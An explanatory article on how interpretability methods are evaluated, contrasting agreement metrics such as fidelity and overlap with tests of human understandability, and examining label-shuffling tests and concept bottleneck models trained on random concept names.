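# Agreement and Understandability as Tests of Interpretability Methods

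## What do agreement and understandability mean as tests of an interpretability method?

Interpretability research tries to help people understand machine-learning models. A model here is a function that turns an input into an output using a great many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Nobody writes those numbers by hand, so nobody knows in advance what any one of them does. An interpretability method produces an explanation of a trained model, such as labels for its internal parts or a short set of rules that behaves much like the model.

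Researchers judge such explanations by agreement and understandability. To test agreement, they count how often the explanation matches the model. To test understandability, they give the explanation to someone and find out what it enables that person to do with the model. Agreement is much easier to measure because it often requires no human subjects.

### A bird classifier and its parts

The example here is a classifier of bird photographs. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on a collection of 11,788 photographs to identify which of 200 species each bird belongs to. Such a network takes in a photograph as pixel values, passes them through layers of arithmetic, and outputs a score for each species. An activation is the value that a neuron or layer takes on a particular photograph. A feature is any quantity computed inside the network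 that can be strong on some photographs and weak on others. It can be one neuron's output or a weighted combination of many neurons' outputs (a direction in activation space). A label is the word or sentence that a person or program attaches to a feature to describe what it responds to, such as "red wing".

A surrogate is a simpler model that researchers build to imitate the classifier. It might be a decision tree, which runs through a few yes-or-no questions (is the bill hooked? are the wings black?) and ends at a species.

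In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the named concepts before training. Koh and colleagues' version computes a score for each of 112 bird attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those scores alone. The prediction for a photograph $x$ is $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps pixels to attribute scores and $f$ maps attribute scores to a species. The best of their bottleneck models got the species wrong on 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, and its error rate on the attributes averaged 3.1%. They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to predict a chosen property from a model's activations, to recover the bird attributes from the ordinary network. The probes' average error was 9.3%.

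Where nobody has supplied a list of concepts, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$a \approx \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0.$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the hope that a network represents more features than its layers have dimensions, with only a few active at a time. Each direction $d_j$ then counts as a feature, but somebody still has to label it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that the measures researchers use to monitor an SAE's training do not show whether its features correspond to meaningful concepts.

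### Two kinds of agreement

The first kind of agreement is between a label and a feature's activations. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed that nearly all the evaluations from 19 earlier studies, though they look quite different, in essence compare two lists. One list contains the feature's activation on each input. The other contains judgments by human annotators or another model of whether the labelled concept is present in each input.

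Their example has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The feature is active on only the first three, so its correct label is "pet". Overlap is the number of pictures that both activate the feature and show the concept, divided by the number that do at least one. Four candidate labels score as follows.

| Label | Share of activating pictures that show the concept (recall) | Share of pictures showing the concept that activate the feature (precision) | Overlap |
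|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the right label is "pet", the overly broad "animal" has the same recall and the overly narrow "dog" has the same precision, but both have lower overlap than "pet".

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured the overlap between regions within images. For each feature of an image classifier, they took the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with regions that people had marked as "lamp", "wheel" and so on. They counted a feature as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04, or one twenty-fifth of the combined area. This is a low threshold, but they found that changing it did not affect how different networks ranked against each other.

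Overlap needs a cut-off between active and inactive. Correlation does without one, by asking whether the activation rises and falls along with the concept:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation on input $i$, $c_i$ is the strength of the concept in that input, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. If we treat the feature as either on or off, its correlation across the six pictures is 1 with "pet", about 0.71 with "dog" and about 0.45 with "cat". Its correlation with "animal" is undefined, because that concept is present in every picture and so does not vary. Most automated interpretability scores for language models take this form. A second language model supplies the $c_i$ by predicting activations from the label.

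The second kind of agreement holds between an explanation and the classifier's outputs. For a surrogate $s$ and a model $m$, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer:

$$\text{fidelity}(s,m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[s(x_i)=m(x_i)\big]$$

This formula does not include the true species. If the network misclassifies a crow as a raven, a tree that also outputs "raven" scores higher on fidelity but lower on accuracy.

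Neither kind of agreement guarantees the other. A feature might track red wings perfectly while the later layers give it no weight. The label "red wing" would then describe the feature well but would not explain how the network picks a species. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes this objection to Network Dissection, since the overlap that method measures does not show whether removing the feature would change anything the network does with the concept.

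A surrogate can have high fidelity to a model and still be wrong about which features the model uses. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a hypothetical dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs, so a classifier could learn to call anything orange a basketball and still score well on held-out images. A surrogate that relied on round shape and black seams could match this classifier on nearly every such image, giving it a fidelity close to 100%. But the classifier would label a photograph of a pumpkin a basketball, and the surrogate would not.

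### What a reader can do

Understandability concerns the reader. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose defining understanding by six clusters of abilities. With the bird classifier, a person might be able to recognize what an output means, assess whether it is adequate, predict the output for a new photograph, intervene by altering the photograph or the network to get a different result, explain how the output came about, or design such a system. The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but Speith and colleagues do not treat the order as strict. Someone who can explain a classifier may still know too little about birds to tell when it errs.

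One reason to test abilities is that people judge their own understanding poorly. Speith and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who had people explain everyday objects with diagrams and found that they systematically overestimated how well they understood those objects. Liking an explanation is also a poor guide to how much it helps. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI. The participants preferred and trusted one style of explanation but caught more of the AI's errors with the other.

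Plausibility is different from understandability. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as how convincing an explanation is, whether or not it is true of the model. A birdwatcher will find "red crown" a convincing reason for "woodpecker", because birdwatchers also use red crowns to identify woodpeckers. "Calls it a gull when there is water in the background" sounds like a poor reason, but the same birdwatcher could immediately use it to predict the classifier's output. The literature does not always separate the two concepts. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) includes understandability to domain experts in its definition of plausibility.

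### Earlier versions of the distinction

By the 1990s, researchers trying to extract readable rules from neural networks treated agreement and understandability as separate criteria. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* traces an influential list of criteria to Andrews and colleagues in 1995. The list includes fidelity and comprehensibility as separate entries, along with accuracy and consistency. In the same decade, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. This algorithm queries a network as often as needed and builds a decision tree from the outputs. On four tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and classifying members of Congress from their votes, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples.

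Craven and Shavlik found comprehensibility "problematic to measure", so they measured the size of the tree instead, counting its internal nodes and the symbols in its questions. The two counts can rank trees differently. On a DNA task, their TREPAN trees had fewer nodes on average than trees from a standard algorithm (9.2 against 11.2) but about twice as many symbols (23.8 against 11.2). They concluded that their trees were as comprehensible as conventional ones, but they did not test this by having people read the trees.

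Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and distinguish three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests the explanation with its intended users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. In forward simulation, a typical task of this kind, participants receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they must find a change that would alter the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants and uses a formal proxy, such as the model's sparsity. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the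 proxy.

All three levels thus assess, directly or by proxy, what a person can understand, and none measures agreement. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a later survey of methods for language models, uses the same three names but takes "functionally-grounded" to mean a check on how well the explanation reflects the model. The term can therefore refer to a proxy for understandability in one paper and to agreement in another.

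In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process) from plausibility (how convincing it is to people). They argued that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would not have needed it.

Faithfulness is a stronger requirement than fidelity. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, using fidelity to test faithfulness relies on an assumption they found in the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They describe this assumption without defending it, and the basketball surrogate shows how it can fail, at least on a limited set of test images. Other tests of faithfulness rely on other assumptions, for example that deleting the words an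 explanation marks as important should change the output. These tests can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) takes three criteria and, for each pair, constructs two explanations of the same output that the two criteria rank in opposite orders. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means little unless the reader knows which test the explanation passed.

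Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that complicates any test based on what users can do. It shades words in a text, supposedly to show which ones mattered to a model's output, but it shades random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users come to trust the sensible-looking shadings and make better decisions, although the shadings have nothing to do with how the model works. In the terms of Speith and colleagues, these users have gained the ability to assess outputs. They are no better at predicting the model's output on a new text or at changing it, so whether the system passes depends on which ability a study measures.

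Forward simulation sits awkwardly between the two criteria. Jacovi and Goldberg classify it as a way to measure fidelity when the explanation is not itself a program that can run. But a participant's prediction comes out right by way of two steps: the participant has to work out what the explanation implies, and the implication has to be true of the model. A low score does not show which step failed. (A high score can also come from participants who know the subject and guess well, so the comparison that matters is with people who saw no explanation.)

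Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, tried to put numbers on the reader's side. They use "correctness" for roughly what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness, and contrast it with understandability. Their concern is the way people generalize from a handful of explanations. One of their test cases is a classifier that sorts sentences into positive and negative, together with a method called SHAP that gives each word a number for its influence on the prediction. In one sentence the word "memorable" gets 0.48, and a reader might conclude that strongly positive words always have a large influence. Zhou and colleagues turn that conclusion into a rule (words more positive than "memorable" get a value between 0.479 and 1) and score it three ways:

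- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies, here 1.6%.
- Validity is the share of those words whose value really falls in the stated range, here 3.1%.
- Sharpness is high when the range is so narrow that a random word's value would seldom land in it. Here it is 99.8%.

The rule is precise but almost always false. Widening its range to run from −0.01 to 1 raises validity to 90.4% but cuts sharpness to 28.6%, and the rule then means little more than that positive words seldom have a strongly negative effect. Zhou and colleagues' best effort, which they call "only a crude understanding", was a set of nine rules covering every word. It reached 89.4% validity on new sentences, where ranges that wide would reach about 75% by chance.

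Their measure checks a specific belief that a reader might form, which counting the nodes of a tree does not do. It also differs from plausibility, because a reader can understand something unexpected, such as that punctuation affects a model's output. But validity compares the rule with SHAP's numbers and does not test whether those numbers describe the model correctly. The researchers also wrote the rules themselves, spending about three hours on each set, so the scores do not show what another reader would understand.

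### The four combinations

An explanation can pass both tests or fail both. A shallow decision tree would pass both if it matched the bird classifier on 95% of new photographs and birdwatchers could use it to predict the classifier's answers. A tree with two thousand questions about unnamed quantities, extracted from a different network, would fail both.

An explanation can easily agree with a model without helping anyone understand it. For example, a printout of every multiplication the classifier performs on a photograph would match the classifier exactly, but no reader could make sense of it. Zhou and colleagues call such a trace the most correct explanation possible, and arguably the least understandable.

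An explanation can also be easy to understand but wrong. Suppose a card for a classifier with 200 bird species reads "red birds are cardinals, all others are crows". Anyone can apply this rule correctly, but the answers will mostly be wrong. Few people would believe the card, but a wrong explanation is harder to catch when it is convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

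## What follows if the labels can be shuffled and the score does not change?

Many agreement scores don't fall when an explanation's wording is wrong, because the wording isn't part of the calculation. This makes a convincing but wrong explanation harder to catch. Suppose a decision tree imitates the bird classifier, and one of its questions is labeled "hooked bill". Changing that label to "black wings" on the diagram would not change the tree's fidelity.

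### The argument

An explanation of this kind has a structure (some features, and the rule that combines them) and a list of labels for the features. Write $E$ for the structure, $L$ for the labels, and $\pi(L)$ for the same labels in a different order. The argument then goes like this:

1. Some scores depend only on the structure and on what the model does. For such a score, $S(E,L)=S(E,\pi(L))$ for every reordering $\pi$.
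2. At most a few of those orderings can be right, yet they all get the same score.
3. An observation supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. For a given structure, this score is equally probable either way:

$$\frac{P(S=s \mid E,\ \text{labels right})}{P(S=s \mid E,\ \text{labels wrong})} = 1$$

4. So a high score is no evidence that the labels are right. It is also no evidence that they are informative, since "thing 1" and "thing 2" would have scored just as well.

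For a given structure, fidelity does not depend on the labels, but it could still correlate with label quality across structures. Perhaps researchers who build high-fidelity surrogates also tend to label them carefully, in which case high fidelity would be weak evidence of good labels. But someone would first have to show that link using a measure that does depend on the labels.

A permutation test quantifies this point. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that urges researchers to compare their findings with random alternatives, notes that 20 random draws can be enough to get a p-value below 0.05. If the labels are shuffled 20 times and the original labels score higher than every shuffle, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Shuffling the labels does not change fidelity, so all 21 fidelity scores tie and the p-value is 21/21, or 1, however high the fidelity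 is.

Fidelity, reconstruction error and task accuracy all leave the labels out. An SAE's reconstruction error, for example, is the distance between an activation vector $a$ and the sum $\sum_j z_j d_j$, and no words appear in either. Overlap with annotated images does use the labels: moving "lamp" to the feature that detects wheels changes which regions go into the comparison. So do automated interpretability scores, which depend on predictions made from the label. (A calculation can include the labels and still hardly respond to them, so shuffling is worth trying there too.)

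Koh and colleagues' bird model is scored on how well it predicts both species and attributes. Swapping two attribute names after training, such as "red wing" and "hooked bill", would not change its error rate on species. It would raise the average error on attributes, because that error is calculated by comparing each attribute score with what annotators recorded under that name.

Whether shuffling the labels changes the score sometimes depends on where a feature gets its value. Suppose a decision tree is a surrogate for a bank's loan model, and it tests whether an applicant's income exceeds 40,000. A program runs this test by looking up the column called "income" in a table. If we swap the words "income" and "age" inside the program, it compares each applicant's age with 40,000 instead. Fidelity would probably collapse, because the program uses the words to find the values. If we swap the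 words only on a printed diagram of the tree, fidelity doesn't change. An SAE's labels are like those on the diagram, because the features get their values from arithmetic on activations and somebody adds the words afterwards.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a classifier sorts 100 wildlife photographs into class 1, meant for zebras, and class 2, meant for everything else. A researcher finds two features in the classifier and writes a rule that the answer is class 1 if feature A is strong and feature B is weak, and class 2 otherwise. Feature A responds to stripes. Feature B responds to water, perhaps because the classifier learned not to mistake ripples for stripes. The rule matches the classifier's answer on 96 of the 100 photographs.

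If someone swaps the labels "stripes" and "water", the rule reads "water and no stripes means class 1", which makes no sense for zebras. But both features still take their values from the same places in the network, so the rule still matches the classifier on 96 photographs.

Next, three groups of people look at the photographs and predict the classifier's answers. Each group has a different version of the rule. They do not see the feature values, and nobody tells them that class 1 is for zebras, because that name is also a label and would reveal the answers.

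| Labels in the rule | Fidelity of the rule | Readers' correct predictions | Difference from no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 96 | 85 | +30 |
| None | 96 | 55 | 0 |
| Swapped | 96 | 30 | −25 |

The true labels contribute 30 correct predictions per 100. A reader who applied the rule perfectly would get 96, so the labels close 30 of the 41 points between the unlabelled rule and its perfect use, or about 73%. The other 11 points are cases where readers slip, for instance over whether wet mud counts as water. (With 100 independent predictions in each group, the standard error of the 30-point difference is about 6 points. A difference of 5 points would have meant little.)

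If the classifier puts 55 of the photographs in class 2, a person could score 55 by answering "class 2" every time. Without the no-label group, someone might overlook this and credit the labels with all 85.

Readers score lower with swapped labels than with no labels because swapping reverses the rule's answer on every photograph that shows stripes or water but not both. If 70 of the 100 photographs are like that, a reader who trusts the labels will get most of those wrong and most of the other 30 right. Readers score 55 points higher with true labels than with swapped ones, which shows that they respond to the labels' content. But this difference overstates how much the true labels help, because it also includes the harm from the swapped ones.

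When labels are shuffled at random, an average of one label returns to its own feature, regardless of the number of features. A label can also move to a similar feature, as when "red wing" moves to a feature for red crowns. Both effects weaken the test by shrinking the measured difference between true and shuffled labels, so a researcher who finds a small difference should check which features received which labels.

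### McDermott's renaming test

The AI researcher Drew McDermott proposed a similar test in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976). Mitchell (2021) quotes his complaint about "wishful mnemonics" in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. McDermott argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what he needs to prove, and may mislead many people, including himself. He advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

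The essay *Truly Part of You* quotes another of McDermott's cases, in which a program stores IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) to represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind. If the programmer renames the second symbol everywhere, the program contains IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) instead. McDermott thought this version "looks much more dubious", but the program does exactly what it did before.

This corresponds to the no-label condition in the zebra example, with the programmer as the only reader. McDermott's measure was whether the programmer "still admires his system", which is an impression and so weaker than a count of correct predictions. *Truly Part of You* sets a stricter test, which is whether somebody else could work out what the symbols refer to. It concludes that suggestive names "don't grow back" once deleted, since nobody given only G1071(G1072,G1073) could tell whether the program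 was about hamburgers, apples or happiness.

Mitchell extends the complaint to the names of benchmarks. Researchers name a test after reading comprehension, a system outscores people on it, and journalists report that computers read better than humans, although the test covers only a narrow version of the skill. People can make the same mistake with interpretability metrics, because an "automated interpretability score" would have the same value under any other name.

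### Do labels on a causal model do any work?

John Wentworth applied the argument to interpretability in a 2022 blog post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. The post disputes the common view that logical, probabilistic and causal models are easy to interpret while neural networks are not. Its example is a small causal model in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. In symbols:

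$$p(x_1,\dots,x_5)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\,p(x_3\mid x_1)\,p(x_4\mid x_2,x_3)\,p(x_5\mid x_4)$$

This formula contains nothing specific to weather. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity. If random strings replaced the labels, the model would have the same content but look much harder to interpret.

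Wentworth accepts the objection that a causal model is not supposed to connect its variables to real things, but holds that making that connection is exactly what interpretability is about. Finding a neuron that responds reliably and specifically to trees is a success because it ties a quantity in the network to something in the world. By this standard, a node named "tree" is no better understood than an unnamed neuron until someone checks what the node tracks.

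Commenters replied that people ground such labels by design. The value of "season" may come from a calendar and the value of "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. These labels work like the column names in the loan example, because swapping the two sources makes the model's predictions go wrong. *syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* explains how this grounding can pass from one person to another. If the model's builder can connect its symbols to the world, and the reader can connect other symbols to the same world, the reader needs only a short translation between the two sets.

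The reply works well for a model's inputs. It is weaker for variables in the middle of a large trained model, because nobody wired those to anything. Even in hand-written programs, variables sometimes hold something other than what their names suggest, which is a common source of bugs. SAE features are the hardest case, because they have no builder who could supply the translation. A concept bottleneck model falls in between. Its concept names are grounded only as far as its training on those concepts succeeded, and training with random concept names is one way to test how much the names matter.

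A reviewer of the post separately objected that its title is too strong. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with 5 parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the smaller model is easier to interpret even without labels. If the models had a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, neither would be interpretable in practice.

### Understanding without labels

In the unlabelled sprinkler model, the formula implies that $x_5$ depends on the other variables only through $x_4$. A reader can therefore correctly predict, without labels, that an intervention on $x_1$ will not affect $x_5$ if $x_4$ is held fixed. But the reader cannot tell which variable is the rain and which is the sprinkler, because $x_2$ and $x_3$ occupy matching positions in the formula.

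A wrong label need not prevent understanding either, if the reader knows what the labeled part actually responds to. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one commenter described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. The commenter called it interpretable because anyone can foresee that it will fail in a deciduous forest in autumn. Wentworth disagreed because the detector does not track trees. They were applying different criteria, since the label "tree" agrees poorly with what the detector responds to, but a reader who knows the rule can predict what the detector will do.

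Experiments on computer programs provide evidence because renaming variables does not change what the code does. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) describes an experiment that used six real functions from utility libraries. Participants saw each function either with its original variable names or with the letters a, b, c and so on. For three of the functions, comprehension time did not differ significantly between versions. Several participants made mistakes, and every mistake involved the original names. The developers presumably chose those names in good faith, so labels can mislead people even when nobody has shuffled them.

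Names usually do help. *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?* (2021) found that adding intermediate variables with meaningful names helped most with the functions that people had found hardest. The experiment was modest, and adding the variables also changed the structure of the code, so the names may not account for all of the improvement.

Deleted names can also be recovered, at least in part. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) describes giving people code with meaningless variable names and asking them to supply meaningful ones. It also cites earlier machine-learning work that predicted variable names with 62% accuracy. Working code gives a reader far more information about the missing names than G1071(G1072,G1073) does. Readers could likewise infer the label of a network feature from other evidence, so how much the label contributes depends on what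 else they have. If the no-label readers in the zebra example had seen the photographs that most strongly activate feature A, many of them would have guessed "stripes", and the label would have contributed less than 30 points.

Language models also rely on names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave models the same code with its original names, with placeholders such as "var0", or with names from an unrelated program. Performance generally fell as the names became less informative and then misleading, and the models' answers often followed the misleading names. The study used older models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, so newer ones may do better. In a control task, inferring the types of variables, names mattered less when the surrounding code determined the answer. In an example from *When Names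 Disappear* (2025), a language model summarized a program's purpose when it had the names but described the code line by line when they were removed.

### What a failed test condemns

If shuffling the labels does not change a score, that is first a flaw in the score, which does not measure whether the labels are correct. In the zebra example, the original labels were correct, but their fidelity was no higher than that of the shuffled labels. The method that produced them may be a good one that nobody has yet tested properly. To count as evidence against the method, a test would have to use a measure that depends on the labels and show that the method's own labels score no better than shuffled ones.

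Labels can score better than shuffled ones without being accurate. The label "animal" is too broad for the pet feature, but it would still beat most labels drawn from a random list. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls eliminating false findings of this kind "a low bar". Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis linked parts of the salmon's brain to the people's emotions.

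Researchers can also randomize the features, the network or the targets. A target is the right answer for an input, such as the true species of a bird. Machine-learning papers often call targets "labels", so "shuffled labels" may mean shuffled targets rather than shuffled feature names. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which concerns networks trained on brain recordings, uses "label permutation" in this sense. On one dataset, it shuffles the targets within each patient, which preserves each patient's mix of answers, and then refits a probe on the network's activations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a more drastic version in which researchers retrain the model on random targets and compare its explanations with those of a properly trained model.

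*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves studies of what people understand out of its framework. Using random features, networks or targets mainly tests what an agreement score depends on. Randomizing the labels can also test understandability, as long as people then have to use those labels.

| What the researcher randomizes | What a score that stays high means | What a score that falls means |
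|---|---|---|
| Labels, with a program computing agreement | The score is no evidence that the labels are right, though they may be. | The original labels fit better than random ones. They may still be too broad or too narrow. |
| Labels, with people predicting the model's output | These readers did not benefit from what the labels say on this task. | Readers used what the labels say. A no-label group is needed to separate help from harm. |
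| Features, by substituting random directions in activation space | The score does not show that the method found special directions. | The chosen directions have some property that random ones lack. The network may not use them. |
| Network, by giving the same architecture random weights | The score does not show that the explanation reflects anything the network learned. | The score depends on training, but this does not show which part of the training matters. |
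| Targets, with only the probe refitted | The probe's accuracy may come from its own flexibility or the number of activations it receives. | The activations carry information about the targets. The network may not use it. |
| Targets, with the whole model retrained (the score is the similarity between the old and new explanations) | The explanations do not depend on what the model learned about the real targets. | The explanations depend on what the model learned. They may still describe it wrongly. |

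## Do classifiers built on named concepts still work when the names are random?

These classifiers often still work with random names. Several groups have replaced concept names with random words before training and produced classifiers about as accurate as the originals. This is surprising because names chosen before training, unlike names swapped afterward, can affect accuracy. They determine which photographs count as examples of each concept, and so what each concept score responds to.

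### Building a bottleneck

Researchers can train the two parts of a model like Koh and colleagues' bird classifier, $g$ (photograph to attribute scores) and $f$ (scores to species), in three ways:

- Independent training fits them separately, and $f$ learns from the attributes that annotators recorded.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, so $g$ also changes in whatever way improves the species predictions.

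In sequential and joint training, $f$ can use any information in the scores that helps it predict the species, even information unrelated to the concepts' names. This unrelated information about the class is called leakage.

Annotating attributes by hand is expensive. Most later versions therefore start from a network that somebody has already trained (the backbone), leave it unchanged and add two small layers. If $a$ is the backbone's activation vector for a photograph, then

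$$c = Pa, \qquad \text{class scores} = Vc + b$$

Each row of the matrix $P$ turns the activations into one concept score. The matrix $V$ holds the final layer's weights, which determine how much each concept counts for or against each class, and $b$ holds one constant for each class.

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, took the concept names from a language model, GPT-3. They prompted it for 500 sentences about each class, split these into short phrases, deleted the class names and kept a varied selection. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, then converted the phrases and the photographs into vectors. A concept's score is the dot product of its phrase's vector and the photograph's vector, so the phrase vectors are the rows of $P$ and only the final layer needs training.

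Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, also got their concepts from a language model but annotated the photographs with Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for whatever a text prompt describes. If the detector finds a "red crest" with enough confidence, the photograph counts as an example of that concept. They trained $P$ on these yes-or-no annotations and then trained $V$ with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. For each photograph, they prompted the detector only with the concepts the language model proposed for that photograph's class.

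In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) reversed the order by first training an SAE on CLIP's activations and then naming each feature with the word whose CLIP vector was closest.

### Random concepts, 2021 to 2023

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They had removed all the fours and fives from the data, so the correct answer for both concepts was always no. The concepts should have been useless and the classifier should have scored 50%, but with sequential training it scored 69%.

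It could do this because the concept scores were probabilities. An image that looks slightly like a four gets a slightly higher "four" score than one that does not, and these small differences preserve some of the layout of the data. The "four" score correlated at −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images varied most. That position alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

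Mahinpei and colleagues then used meaningless concepts. For each concept, they drew a random flat surface through the space of pixel values and counted every image on one side as having the concept. The digits were now 0, 1, 6 and 7. The table gives the final classifier's accuracy at telling odd digits from even ones when it received either the correct yes-or-no answers or the graded scores.

| Number of random concepts | Yes-or-no answers | Graded scores |
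|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that used the pixels directly scored 99%. Yes-or-no answers reduce leakage, but 100 meaningless answers still contain a lot of information about an image.

Sensible concepts also leak information. In another of their experiments, a model had to predict whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but it had concepts for only two of them. Someone who knows the signs of two quantities can get 75% right, since the answer is certain when the signs agree and equally likely to be yes or no when they differ. A jointly trained model exceeded 90%, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third quantity.

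In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023), Yan, Wang and colleagues tested random names on the bird photographs, using CLIP to compute the scores. Each random concept was one to five English words. With 512 concepts, random words did as well as attributes written by GPT-3, and reducing the number to 256 lowered their accuracy only slightly. With 64, their accuracy fell sharply. When there were few concepts, even a list of randomly colored wings ("red wings", "yellow wings") did better than random words. Yan and colleagues suggested that CLIP's vectors for random phrases are nearly perpendicular to each other, so 512 of them preserve everything in an image vector of 512 numbers.

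Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, got a similar result using CLIP with no bottleneck and no trained final layer. CLIP compares a photograph with prompts such as "A photo of a waffle, which has a round shape" and picks the class whose prompts match best on average. With descriptions written by GPT-3, average accuracy over eight datasets was 58.56%. It was 58.57% with random words and characters in their place, and 57.34% with the class name alone. Leakage does not explain the result, because the class name stays in every prompt. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging over many differently worded prompts.

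### How a final layer can undo random concepts

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain the bottleneck results with linear algebra. Suppose a backbone has only two activations, and the original classifier answers "cardinal" if $a_1 - a_2$ is positive and "crow" otherwise. Someone now inserts a concept layer with arbitrary numbers in it:

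$$P=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad c_1 = 2a_1+a_2, \qquad c_2 = a_1+a_2$$

and names the two scores "teapot" and "Tuesday". This matrix has an inverse, which recovers the activations:

$$P^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad a_1 = c_1-c_2, \qquad a_2 = -c_1+2c_2$$

Subtracting gives $a_1-a_2 = 2c_1-3c_2$, so a final layer with weights 2 and −3 gives the same answer as the original classifier on every photograph. For example, activations of 3 and 1 produce scores of 7 and 4, and $2\cdot 7-3\cdot 4 = 2 = 3-1$.

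The explanation "twice teapot minus three times Tuesday" has perfect fidelity to this classifier, because it is the calculation the classifier performs. But it doesn't help a person looking at a photograph, because neither word describes what its score measures.

The trick fails with the teapot score alone, because activations of (3, 1) and (2, 3) both give a score of 7, but the original classifier calls one bird a cardinal and the other a crow. There must be at least as many random concepts as dimensions in which the activations actually vary. If $a_2$ equaled $-a_1$ on every photograph, the activations would vary along a single line, and the teapot score would be enough.

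Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general version under three assumptions:

- The activations lie in a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, so that $a = Uz$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and a vector $z$ of $m$ numbers.
- The original classifier is linear, with class scores $Wa$.
- $P$ has at least $m$ rows of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and any further function applied to the concept scores is reversible.

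The matrix $PU$ then has a left inverse with probability 1. Writing this as $(PU)^{\dagger}$, and leaving out the optional further function,

$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}c, \qquad \text{class scores} = WU(PU)^{\dagger}c$$

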